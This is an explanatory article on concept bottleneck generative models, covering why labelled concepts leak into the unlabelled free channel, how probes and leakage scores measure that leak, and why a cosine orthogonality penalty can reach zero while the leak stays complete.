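# Keeping named concepts out of the free channel of concept bottleneck generative models

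## What the free channel is for, and why it picks up named concepts

A concept bottleneck generative model is a neural network that produces images, text or other data through an internal layer of human-readable properties, called the *concept bottleneck*. People can read this layer to see which properties the model has registered in a sample, and they can overwrite a property and generate again. A property such as "smiling" in a photograph or "legal text" in a document counts as a *concept* here if the training data carry labels for it. The idea began with classifiers in 2020, and *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) extended it to three families of image generator.

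Labels never describe everything in a photograph, so a generator's bottleneck also has an unlabelled part. Training tends to copy the labelled concepts into that part. A user who then switches "smiling" off may still get the same smiling face.

### Architecture and objective

Take a face generator with two labelled concepts, smiling and dark hair. An encoder network turns a photograph $x$ into a pair of vectors. The vector $\hat c$ has one entry per concept, the predicted probability that the person is smiling or has dark hair. The vector $u$ might have a few hundred entries, and no labels constrain any of them. A decoder network receives both vectors and builds an image $\hat x$:

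$$x \longrightarrow (\hat c, u) \longrightarrow \hat x$$

The part that carries $\hat c$ is the *known channel*, and $u$ is the *free channel* (also called unknown, unsupervised or residual in papers). The same form covers other kinds of data. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies it to gene expression in individual cells, with concepts such as cell type and drug treatment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text, in the language model Steerling-8B.

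Training minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{gen}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{con}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}$$

The generation loss $\mathcal L_{\text{gen}}$ is the generator's usual training loss, such as reconstruction error in an autoencoder, denoising error in a diffusion model, or token prediction error in a language model. The concept loss $\mathcal L_{\text{con}}$ compares $\hat c$ with the labels $c$. The last term, the *suppression* term, rises with some measure of overlap between the known and free channels. The weights $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. Some remedies restrict the architecture instead and have no suppression term.

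This objective is older than the name "concept bottleneck". *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014) added two loss terms to an ordinary autoencoder. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes them as a misclassification penalty and a cross-covariance penalty that separates the class from everything else.

Setting a concept by hand is an *intervention*. To edit an existing sample, Andersson and colleagues encode it to get $\hat c$ and $u$, overwrite the chosen entry of $\hat c$, and decode with the same $u$. Keeping $u$ fixed makes the result an edit of the same face rather than a different face with the requested expression.

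### Why a generator needs a free channel

A classifier can sometimes manage without a free channel because its output contains so little information. Naming one of 200 bird species takes under eight bits, and a few dozen yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape may well supply them. When the concepts fall short, the gap is often small. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) build such a case from CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups of five. A classifier given only the group as a concept can narrow the answer to five classes, for 20 percent accuracy, and a free channel has to supply only the choice among the five. Zabounidis and colleagues also point out that with a complete set of concepts, a free channel has nothing legitimate to add, so the designer can drop it.

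A generator, by contrast, needs more information than the named concepts provide. CelebA, a common training set of celebrity faces, labels each picture with 40 yes/no attributes, which carry at most 40 bits. An uncompressed 64 by 64 pixel colour picture takes up 98,304 bits. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the picture contains much less information than that, but still far more than 40 bits. Pose, lighting, background and the person's identity have to come from another source.

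Ismail and colleagues removed the free channel from one of their models to see what it contributed. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose to 44.1, while their intact models scored between 8.2 and 9.3 on celebrity faces. Interventions also succeeded less often without the free channel.

The free channel $u$ therefore has to meet two conflicting requirements. Together with the concepts $c$, it must hold enough information to rebuild $x$. By itself, it should reveal nothing about $c$, which means that the mutual information $I(u;c)$, the number of bits that knowing $u$ gives about $c$, should be zero. Any named-concept information that remains in $u$ is *residual leakage*. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) treats independence of the two channels as a precondition for a valid edit.

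The first of two qualifications to this ideal is that concepts may be correlated with everything else in the sample. Andersson and colleagues assume that the concepts and the remaining factors are drawn independently, which is convenient but often false. In photographs of celebrities, for example, lipstick is correlated with many other features, so an accurate description of the rest of the picture gives some clue to whether lipstick is present. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) includes an experiment that gradually strengthens the correlation between the concept and the remaining factors. The error of the edited output against the true answer rose smoothly from 0.011 to 0.206, but a classifier still recognised the requested concept every time. So moderate correlation, at least in that synthetic setting, damages the rest of the sample before it damages the requested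 concept.

The other qualification is that independence does not guarantee a clean edit. Szabó and colleagues give a counterexample with two types of car, $c = 0$ or $1$, seen from a uniformly random angle $v$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Suppose the encoder stores $u = v(2c-1)$, which is the true angle for one type and its mirror image for the other. The distribution of $u$ is the same for both types, so $u$ carries no information about the type, and the decoder can still rebuild every picture exactly. But if you change the type and keep $u$ fixed, the car also flips to the mirrored angle. They call this the reference ambiguity and prove that it is possible for models that learn from pairs of images with weak labels, though it often did not appear in their experiments on synthetic data. Leakage is the more ordinary problem, because training favours it.

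### Why training copies concepts into the free channel

When $\lambda$ is zero, the objective contains only the generation loss and the concept loss. If $\hat c$ is always right, this objective has the same value for a clean solution and a leaky one. In the clean solution, $u$ holds everything about the photograph except the concepts, and the decoder takes the smile from $\hat c$. In the leaky solution, $u$ also holds a copy of the smile, and the decoder uses that copy instead. Both solutions produce identical images, so their generation loss is the same. Their concept loss is also the same because it depends only on $\hat c$.

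*Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them* (2017) describes the extreme case as a shortcut in which the encoder and decoder can use one part of the code and leave the rest unused, if that part is large enough to represent the whole image. Madsen and colleagues similarly say that, in their language model, a reconstruction loss alone does not keep known concepts out of the free channel.

A variational autoencoder's loss penalizes information in the latent code. In the design of Andersson and colleagues, this penalty applies to a shared vector, from which two small networks derive $\hat c$ and $u$. Once the smile is in the shared vector, sending it down both channels adds nothing to the penalty, so the penalty does not keep it out of $u$.

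So far the clean and leaky solutions are tied. In real models the leaky one does better, because $\hat c$ is sometimes wrong. If the concept prediction is wrong on 5 percent of photographs, the clean solution draws the wrong mouth on those, which raises its generation loss, while the leaky solution draws them correctly. Label errors have a similar effect. If an annotator marked a smiling face as not smiling, the concept loss pushes $\hat c$ towards the mistake, and the generation loss, which depends on the actual pixels, pushes information about the smile into $u$. Andersson and colleagues worry about this sort of noise in biological annotations, and they feed $\hat c$ into every layer of the decoder instead of only at the input, as is usual.

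There is also a difference in what the two channels can express. A closed-mouth smile and a broad grin have the same label, yet the decoder has to draw one or the other. The shape of the mouth must therefore travel through $u$, and the shape of the mouth gives the label away. A leak-free $u$ would have to describe the mouth relative to the label, as something like "broad, for a smile", so that the same code also made sense for a straight face. Such a code exists in principle. The generation loss offers no reward for finding it, and the direct description is right there. (The known channel need not be a single number: Ismail and colleagues give every concept a pair of vectors and blend them according to the predicted probability. That narrows the gap in expressiveness without touching the tie described above.)

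The size of the free code also matters. Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Information Factorization*, note that a network may ignore a label vector that is small compared with its other inputs, and that this is less likely when the label vector is large relative to the free code. Szabó and colleagues similarly found that reconstruction alone may fail to separate the factors when the code has too many dimensions.

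The free channel also gets a head start because it becomes useful to the decoder before the concept predictions do. These predictions are close to noise at the first step, which Madsen and colleagues identify as a problem for their model. A decoder that gets noise from $\hat c$ and useful information from $u$ learns to rely on $u$. When $\hat c$ becomes accurate some thousands of steps later, it repeats what $u$ already supplies, so the gradient that would teach the decoder to use it is weak. Madsen and colleagues counter this by feeding the decoder true labels in place of predictions at the start and gradually phasing them out. It is hard to say how much of the final leakage comes from this head start, since the other pressures act throughout training.

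### What happens to an edit

A user encodes a photograph of a smiling woman, and the entry for "smiling" in $\hat c$ is correctly 0.98. The user sets it to 0 and decodes. The vector $u$ is unchanged and still encodes raised cheeks and a wide mouth. Since the decoder learned to draw mouths from $u$, the output still shows a smiling woman.

Creswell and colleagues reported this behaviour in 2017 in a face editor with an attribute entry and a free code. Changing the attribute entry while holding the free code fixed could have unpredictable effects, including leaving the attribute unchanged in the generated face. They inferred that the free code already held part of the information about the attribute. The unpredictability makes sense because $\hat c$ and $u$ nearly always agreed about the smile in training, so the loss barely constrained what the decoder does when they disagree. It may follow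 $u$ or produce something halfway between the two.

The concept predictions don't reveal this problem, because they can be perfectly accurate on held-out photographs while the decoder makes no use of them. In that case, a prediction of "smiling: 0.98" doesn't explain the smile in the output. Zabounidis and colleagues raise the same objection for classifiers, whose later layers may rely on the free channel's version of a concept. A concept can be present in $u$ without the decoder relying on it, so presence and reliance need to be measured separately.

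The failure persists in current systems. Traeuble and colleagues trained a single-cell model on tissue from patients with inflammatory bowel disease and tried to convert 6,342 stem cells from the rectum into their counterparts from the ileum, the last part of the small intestine. The edit ratio, which measures how far the decoder's output moves when the concept flips, was 0.04. The edited cells were at a distance of 0.231 from real ileal cells, compared with 0.244 for unedited cells from outside the ileum, so the edit had almost no effect.

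A decoder may barely respond to a concept because of leakage or because the concept has little effect on the data, but here the two tissues differ measurably. The model already had a suppression term, a penalty on linear covariance. Making that penalty twenty times stronger raised the edit ratio to 0.22 and hardly changed the distance (0.234). Keeping that strength and adding a penalty that also covers nonlinear dependence raised the ratio to 0.67 and reduced the distance to 0.100. These are three training runs on one dataset, but they point fairly clearly to leftover dependence between the channels as the cause of the weak response.

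Leakage also runs in the reverse direction. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that standard training requires a known concept's component to predict that concept but does not stop it from also carrying unlabelled information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats leakage inside concept representations separately from leakage through side channels.

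### Five kinds of remedy

Designers have tried to keep named concepts out of $u$ in five main ways:

- An orthogonality or covariance penalty raises the loss when the two channels point in similar directions or vary together across a batch.
- An adversary is a second network that learns to predict the concepts from $u$ during training, while the encoder learns to make it fail.
- A mutual-information loss estimates how many bits $u$ and the concepts share, including nonlinear dependence, and pushes the estimate down.
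- A capacity limit makes $u$ smaller, noisier or sparser, so that it has less room for a second copy of anything.
- Training on interventions changes concepts at random during training, generates from the altered bottleneck, and penalises the model when the output lacks the requested concept.

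## Measuring how much concept information the free channel holds

Comparing these remedies requires estimating how much concept information remains in $u$ after training. Nobody can compute the mutual information $I(u;c)$ exactly for a real generator, because $u$ has hundreds of continuous entries and their joint distribution with the concepts is unknown. Researchers can instead train a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts a concept from $u$. If the probe does better than guessing on new data, $u$ contains information about that concept.

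### The probing procedure

The generator stays frozen so that training the probe cannot change what $u$ contains. The experimenter runs the encoder over photographs that the generator did not train on and stores each $u$ with its concept labels. The experimenter then trains the probe on one portion of these pairs, uses another to decide when to stop training, and scores the probe on the rest. Each concept needs at least one linear probe, usually logistic regression, and one non-linear probe, such as a neural network with one or two hidden layers.

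The probe should receive the same vector as the decoder. The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder gets a random draw from that distribution. Probing the mean overstates the leak, because the randomness of the draw hides some of the concept information from the decoder. In a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise over many steps, $u$ may differ from step to step, so one probe at one noise level isn't enough. For text, the labels that Madsen and colleagues use mark that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so a probe on single tokens has to pool its predictions over the chunk before they can be scored.

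A probe's accuracy means little without the base rate. If 30 percent of the photographs show a smile, a classifier that ignores $u$ and always predicts "not smiling" is right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy can also stay at 70 percent when $u$ does leak information. Suppose $u$ sorts the photographs into two equal groups, with smiles in 45 percent of one and 15 percent of the other. "Not smiling" is still the best prediction in both groups, so accuracy doesn't change, even though $u$ carries 0.08 bits about the smile. Cross-entropy can detect this leak because it scores the predicted probabilities rather than the yes/no predictions.

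### From probe loss to bits

The entropy $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about a concept before anyone looks at $u$, and $H(c\mid u)$ is the uncertainty left afterwards. The leak is the difference:

$$I(u;c) = H(c) - H(c\mid u)$$

The second term is the unknown one. A probe supplies a stand-in for it. Call the probe's predicted probabilities $q(c\mid u)$ and the true ones $p(c\mid u)$. The probe's cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct label, splits into two parts:

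$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(c\mid u)\right] = H(c\mid u) + \mathbb{E}_u\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(c\mid u)\,\|\,q(c\mid u)\big)\right]$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least $H(c\mid u)$, and substituting it into the first equation gives a lower bound:

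$$I(u;c) \;\ge\; H(c) - \text{probe cross-entropy}$$

A concept present in 30 percent of samples has entropy $H(c) = -0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.7\log_2 0.7 = 0.881$ bits. If the probe reaches a loss of 0.60 bits, then $u$ holds at least $0.881 - 0.60 = 0.28$ bits about the concept, or about a third of the concept's entropy. A better probe might raise this lower bound.

It is easy to mistake nats for bits here, because most deep-learning libraries use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats. A loss of 0.60 nats is 0.87 bits, which would put the demonstrated leak below 0.02 bits instead of the 0.28 bits that results from reading the loss as 0.60 bits.

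The bound also holds only for the true average loss, which must be estimated on held-out data and so has sampling error. If the losses on single samples have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, a test set of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.008 bits. An overconfident probe can have a higher loss than always predicting the base rate, which makes the estimate negative even though real leakage cannot be. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, got negative values from a closely related estimate. They rescaled each classifier's probabilities on a validation set to make its confidence match its accuracy, and found gradient-boosted decision trees more reliable than a small neural network or a random forest.

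Adding the bounds for several concepts can count the same bits twice when the concepts overlap, as lipstick and heavy make-up do. A single probe that predicts all the labels jointly avoids this.

### Why a failed probe proves little

Because the inequality holds in only one direction, a low probe loss shows that the free channel leaks concept information. A high loss does not rule out a leak, since the probe may have been too weak to detect it.

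Suppose the free channel contains two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The concept is present when exactly one of them is 1, so $c = a \oplus b$, the exclusive or (XOR). Together the bits determine the concept, so the channel leaks one full bit of information about it. Either bit alone gives no information about the concept. For example, the concept is present half the time whether $a$ is 0 or 1.

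If the four cases are plotted as the corners of a square, the two "present" cases are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the two "absent" cases. Logistic regression minimises its loss by predicting 50 percent for every case, which gives a loss of one bit and an estimated leak of zero. A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four cases correctly, but minimising the loss doesn't produce that line. The covariance of $c$ with each bit is zero, so a linear suppression penalty would not detect the leak either. A network with two hidden units can separate the cases exactly. Let $h_1 = \max(0, a+b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1)$. Then $h_1 - 2h_2$ equals 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

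This is a toy example, but a model can keep such codes if the penalty covers only linear dependence. In the bowel-tissue experiment described earlier, adding a penalty on non-linear dependence tripled the edit ratio, which suggests that real models keep non-linear remnants.

A neural probe can detect more than a simpler probe, but it can still miss information that is present. If the concept were the parity of thirty bits instead of two, an ordinary network trained on a few thousand samples would probably fail as well. A failed probe therefore supports at most a limited claim, such as "a two-layer network trained on 20,000 samples recovered no more than 0.01 bits". The choice of probe matters in practice because newly trained classifiers can recover concepts that an adversary missed during training.

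### Probes that learn the task themselves

Powerful probes raise the opposite concern. A large enough network can detect smiles in raw pixels, so if it detects them from an internal vector, that may be due more to what the probe learned than to how the vector represents smiles. Language model researchers have developed two safeguards against this.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, trained the same type of probe to predict these labels, and subtracted the probe's accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real task. A probe that does well on random labels is memorising words, so its success on the real labels is weaker evidence that the representation encodes them. For faces, the equivalent would be to give each person in the dataset a random binary label. If the probe predicts those labels on new photographs of the same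 people, it is recognising individuals, and it could be predicting hair colour by memorising each person's usual colour. Putting all of a person's photographs in either the training set or the test set prevents this.

Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, also counts how much data the probe needs. In one version, the probe predicts each block of labels after training on all the earlier blocks, starting with a small one. The total loss over all the blocks is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has $u$. For the 30 percent concept, 10,000 labels take about 8,810 bits at the base rate. If the probe reaches its final loss of 0.60 bits per label after 200 examples, the total is about 6,060 bits. If it does no better than the base rate until it has had 8,000 examples, and then reaches the same final loss, the total is about 8,250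 bits. A score based only on the final loss would be the same for both free channels.

These guards matter less for leakage than for most probing studies, at least when testing whether a concept is present in $u$. The lower bound holds however the probe arrived at its predictions, provided that the test data are really new, so a concept that takes 8,000 examples to extract is still in $u$. The guards help more with guessing whether the decoder uses the information, because the decoder could easily have learned to use anything that a small probe picks up within 200 examples.

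### Concepts that the rest of the picture gives away

Because concepts are correlated with the rest of the sample, a probe can sometimes predict a concept from $u$ even though the model hasn't copied it there. For example, a face generator with a label for lipstick but none for eye make-up has to encode the eye make-up in $u$, and a probe can guess lipstick from that. Reducing this leak to zero would require removing the eye make-up from the picture, or at least disguising it.

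The right baseline in such a case is conditional. Let $r$ stand for the unlabelled features that $u$ legitimately carries. The quantity of interest is what $u$ adds about the concept once $r$ is known:

$$I(u;c\mid r) = I(u,r;c) - I(r;c) \;\ge\; I(u;c) - I(r;c)$$

$r$ is hard to obtain except in synthetic data, where the experimenter knows it exactly. With CelebA, one could train the generator on eight of the forty attributes and use the other thirty-two as a rough substitute for $r$. For lipstick, a more direct method is to train a second classifier on photographs with the mouth blanked out. If it reaches a loss of 0.70 bits on the 30 percent concept, the rest of the face accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.28 bits, leaving an excess of 0.10 bits.

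The true excess could be above or below 0.10, because both losses come from imperfect classifiers. A weak probe on $u$ makes the excess too small, while a weak classifier on the blanked photographs makes it too large. The two should at least get the same amount of data and tuning. Still, an unconditional figure for a concept like lipstick is nearly impossible to interpret without a comparison like this.

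### Presence and use

Madsen and colleagues write that a probe shows that information is decodable, "not that the model uses it". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out more generally that no property of the representation alone can guarantee successful interventions, because their success also depends on the network that takes the representation as input.

Its example is a classifier of bird species with 22 labelled concepts and 500 free activations. After training that required the right species when true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the classifier responded well to interventions despite its enormous free channel. The final layer was linear, so its weights show which inputs it relies on. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five heaviest inputs matched those of a classifier with no free channel. Without the extra training, the overlap was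 2.01. (The weights don't reveal whether the 500 activations held unused copies of the 22 concepts, only that the final layer gave the labelled concepts most of the weight.)

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, directly measure how much the model uses the free channel, again in classifiers. They run the classifier once normally and once with the free channel replaced by a distribution that doesn't depend on the input, such as the average over the training set. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two predictions agree. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, in some cases even when the concepts sufficed for the task. For a score of 60 percent on 1,000 test inputs, they mistakenly give a 95 percent interval of 58 to 62 percent; the inequality they cite gives roughly 56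 to 64 percent.

The score can't be used unchanged for generators. Pose and background come from the free channel, so switching it off should change the picture. The test has to measure one concept at a time, using a separate classifier to check the output for it. There are three ways to do this.

The simplest test is to change $c$ and keep $u$ fixed, which is the ordinary intervention from the previous section. The share of outputs that show the requested value is the model's steerability for that concept. The new value has to differ from the old one. If the photograph already shows a smile and the user sets "smiling" to 1, both channels agree, and we can't tell from the output which one the decoder follows.

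Another test swaps $u$ between samples. For example, the decoder can be given the concepts $c$ from a photograph with a smile and the free vector $u$ from one without. If the output shows a smile, the decoder used the known channel; if not, it probably used the copy in $u$. Only pairs whose labels disagree are informative. Over many such pairs, each concept's score is the share of outputs that match the sample that supplied $c$. Unlike values set by hand, both halves come from real samples, though their combination may still be absent from the training data, such as a full beard with lipstick. The rest of the picture also needs checking, because the mirrored car of Szabó and colleagues would pass this test and every probe on $u$ while facing the wrong way.

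The third test keeps $c$ fixed and draws $u$ at random many times. If the smile appears in some outputs but not others, it depends on $u$. The draws should come from other real samples or from the generator's usual sampling distribution, because a decoder given arbitrary noise may fail for reasons unrelated to leakage.

Zabounidis and colleagues ran classifier versions of all three tests in 2023, and their results show why one test is not enough. The figures below are accuracies in identifying bird species on a dataset where the concepts are sufficient for the task. The methods differ in how they separate the channels. Whitening rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated within a batch.

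| Free channel | True concepts filled in | Concepts from another image | Free vector randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Present, no suppression | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Whitening | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Mutual-information loss | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Whitening and the mutual-information loss perform equally well when given the true concepts. When given another bird's concepts, however, the whitened model still names the correct species 60 percent of the time, which it can only do through the free channel. Even the unsuppressed model improves from 0.79 without intervention to 0.93 with true concepts, so improvement under correct interventions is not evidence that the channel is free of concept information. On a set of knee X-rays, a different test distinguished the two methods. Whitening and the mutual-information loss both scored low with random concepts (0.38 and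 0.40), as they should, but randomising the free vector separated them (0.56 and 0.66).

Probes and functional tests can disagree. If a probe can predict the concept from $u$ but the outputs follow $c$, then $u$ contains a copy of the concept that the generator doesn't use. Editing through $c$ still works, but later fine-tuning could lead the generator to use the copy. If the probe fails but the outputs follow $u$, the probe was too weak to detect the concept information.

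### The 2025 leakage scores

Two groups published information-theoretic leakage scores for concept classifiers in 2025. Both groups' scores measure information that leaks into the predicted concepts $\hat c$, from which a classifier predicts a label $y$.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the true concept:

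$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Interconcept leakage does the same for pairs of concepts. Write $\bar I(v;w)$ for the mutual information of two variables divided by the geometric mean of their entropies, $\sqrt{H(v)H(w)}$. Then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \bar I(\hat c_i;\hat c_j) - \bar I(c_i;c_j)\right)$$

Averaging over concepts and pairs gives the score for a whole model. Both formulas subtract the dependence already present in the true labels, so a tumour's grade can predict its stage as well as it does in real patients without counting as leakage.

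Parisini and colleagues compared the scores with how much accuracy a classifier loses under full intervention, when true concepts replace all its predicted ones. They measured this loss relative to a final layer trained on true concepts. Across six synthetic datasets, the loss correlated with the concepts-task score at 0.54 to 0.84 and with the interconcept score at 0.48 to 0.86. They call the concepts-task correlation significant on all six, but on one dataset the p-value is 0.059. Such scores are useful in practice because concept and task accuracy do not always reflect this loss. Two of their models had perfect accuracy on both, but under full intervention one lost nothing and the other lost 67 percentage points.

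They also tested an older probing measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which trains small networks to predict one concept's label from another concept's representation. The score was well above zero for models that cannot leak by construction, and it varied so much between training runs that it often couldn't separate a leaky model from a clean one. Probes of $u$ could have the same faults. Retraining each probe with several random seeds and running it on a channel known to be clean would reveal both.

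Makonnen and colleagues condition on the true concepts instead of subtracting:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

They estimate each term from a classifier's held-out loss, using one classifier that takes only $c$ as input and another that takes $c$ and $\hat c$. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) used the same conditional quantity a year earlier. Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on synthetic data in which they could set the amount of leakage. It fell as they reduced the leakage in nearly all their configurations, which shows that it tracks leakage, though how smoothly it fell depended on the classifier, the noise and the number of concepts. Parisini and colleagues have better evidence on the separate question of whether it predicts the outcome of interventions.

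A third score, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), compares how well classifiers predict the label from learned concepts and from true ones, then averages the gaps where the learned concepts do better.

### What has to change for a generator

None of these scores measures the free channel, so a low score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four classifier designs using the scores of Parisini and colleagues. Three had concepts-task leakage between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, with interconcept leakage of zero, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A generator that sent everything through $u$ and ignored $\hat c$ could score just as low.

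So $u$ has to take the place of $\hat c$. A generator also has no class label $y$. Its target is the entire sample, and estimating how many bits a photograph shares with anything is far harder than doing so for one of 200 species. For leakage into the free channel, the concept itself can serve as the target, which leads back to the probe bound. Dividing by the entropy gives a score between 0 and 1 for each concept:

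$$L_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{H(c_i) - \text{probe cross-entropy}_i}{H(c_i)}\right)$$

In the worked example above, $L = 0.32$. The baseline to subtract from $L$ is zero if the concept is independent of everything else. For a concept like lipstick, which is not independent, the baseline is the conditional figure.

Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from distances between neighbouring points, and they warn that the bias of such estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Their scores compare single numbers with single numbers. For vector-valued concepts, they did not subtract the true-label term and compared models with one another instead. Comparing a free channel of 512 entries with one of 64 would raise the same problem. A probe's loss is always in bits per label, so its bound is valid at any channel size, although the larger channel may need more data to probe equally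 well.

Finally, someone would have to show that the adapted score predicts steerability. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers. Zabounidis and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the concepts and the free channel after training, then tested how well it predicted accuracy with the true concepts filled in. On CIFAR-100, it explained 79 to 88 percent of the variance in that accuracy for free channels of 8 to 32 entries, but at most 10 percent for channels of one or two. On the bird dataset, linear correlation predicted accuracy better than mutual information at most sizes. These percentages are rough because they are based on four methods and three training runs at each size.

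No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full procedure on the free channel of a generative concept bottleneck, with linear and non-linear probes for each named concept and a baseline for correlated concepts. Madsen and colleagues report a held-out measure of dependence between the channels of Steerling-8B, but it covers only linear dependence. The closest related work is on ordinary vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) probed such models at several stages, down to the few top scores from which the model picks its next word. Even those scores contained details of the image unrelated to the question, in some cases as many as a direct projection of the model's full internal state.

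## A cosine orthogonality penalty in image and protein generators

Ismail and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck generative models and tried to keep named concepts out of the free channel with a penalty on the angle between it and the concept channel. The penalty takes little compute and needs no second network, and a later project applied it to protein language models with up to 3 billion parameters. However, the penalty can fall to zero while the free channel holds a complete copy of every named concept.

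### Two vectors for each concept

The bottleneck adapts a design for classifiers called the concept embedding model. Let $h$ be the activations that enter it. For each concept $i$, a small network computes two vectors from $h$: $w_i^+$ represents the concept as present and $w_i^-$ represents it as absent. Another small network takes the pair and predicts the probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present. The bottleneck then passes on a mixture of the two vectors:

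$$w_i = \hat c_i\, w_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\, w_i^-$$

If "smiling" has a probability of 0.98, nearly all of the mixture comes from $w_i^+$. Setting the probability to 0 by hand passes on only $w_i^-$. Another network computes an *unknown embedding* from $h$, without labels or mixing, and this is the free channel $u$. The bottleneck joins the $k$ concept mixtures and $u$, each of length $m$, into one vector of $m(k+1)$ numbers.

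With eight concepts, $u$ takes up a ninth of the bottleneck, and with forty it takes up 1/41. That limits how much $u$ can hold, but the known embeddings can carry unlabelled detail too, because both $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ come from $h$, which describes the whole face. When a user switches a smile off, the decoder receives a $w_i^-$ that the network computed from a smiling face. The decoder rarely received such a vector in training, since smiling faces nearly always had $\hat c_i$ close to 1. If that $w_i^-$ still contains signs of the smile, the edit can fail even when $u$ contains none.

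Ismail and colleagues put the bottleneck in a different place in each family of generator:

- In a variational autoencoder, it is the first layer of the decoder.
- In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random noise into images, its output is the input to the generator. An ordinary GAN has no encoder and so cannot match a labelled photograph to a noise vector. They therefore add an encoder and train it with a loss that combines the two kinds of model.
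- In StyleGAN2, a more elaborate GAN, it follows the network that preprocesses the noise, so that every later layer receives the concepts.
- In a diffusion model, it follows the middle block of the U-Net, the network that removes the noise.

In the diffusion version, the penalty can't stop information about a smile from bypassing both channels. A U-Net normally has skip connections, which link its early layers directly to its late ones, and the information can travel through these instead of the middle block. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* makes a different objection, that a bottleneck inside the network suits a single-step generator such as a GAN better than a model that generates over many steps. The paper instead builds the concepts into the compressed representation on which the diffusion process operates.

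### The penalty

The suppression term averages the absolute cosine between $u$ and each concept's embedding, then adds up the results over the batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sup}} = \sum_{\text{batch}} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\cos(w_i, u)\right|, \qquad \cos(w_i,u)=\frac{w_i\cdot u}{\|w_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

Two vectors with a cosine of 1 or −1 lie along the same line, and two with a cosine of 0 are perpendicular. Ismail and colleagues wanted to prevent the unknown concepts from being transformations of the known ones, because that would make the output harder to control.

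The formula uses only embeddings, not labels, which helps when labels are scarce. For images without labels, training drops the concept loss and keeps the other two terms. A GAN trained with labels on about a fifth of the images could be steered as well as one trained with labels on all of them. But the penalty also can't distinguish a smile from anything else that $w_i$ encodes. If the embedding for "smiling" also encodes the shape of the mouth, the penalty applies to both equally.

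An earlier version, presented at a 2023 workshop, had a third loss term, which Ismail and colleagues called a "concept sensitivity loss" in the abstract but did not define there. The name suggests that it made the output respond to the concepts, which would directly address the decoder's use of the known channel. The 2024 paper lists only the concept loss and the orthogonality loss and never mentions the third term, so there is no way to tell whether it failed or was unnecessary.

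### A complete leak at zero cosine

Suppose a concept is either present ($s=1$) or absent ($s=-1$), with equal probability. Let the known embedding be $(s,0)$ and the free channel be $u=(0,s)$. Then

$$\cos\big((s,0),(0,s)\big) = \frac{s\cdot 0 + 0\cdot s}{1\cdot 1} = 0$$

The penalty is at its minimum on every sample, yet the second entry of $u$ is the concept itself. A linear probe on $u$ would predict the concept perfectly, and $I(u;c)$ is one bit, the maximum for a yes/no concept.

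Gradient descent can easily reach this solution. A plain copy, $u=(s,0)$, has a penalty of 1. Rotating it by an angle $\theta$ gives $u=(s\cos\theta,\, s\sin\theta)$ and a penalty of $|\cos\theta|$, which falls steadily to zero as $\theta$ increases to 90 degrees. At every angle, the decoder can recover $s$ by multiplying the first entry by $\cos\theta$ and the second by $\sin\theta$ and adding the results, a weighted sum that the first layer of a neural network can compute. The generation loss can therefore stay the same throughout the rotation while the penalty falls to zero.

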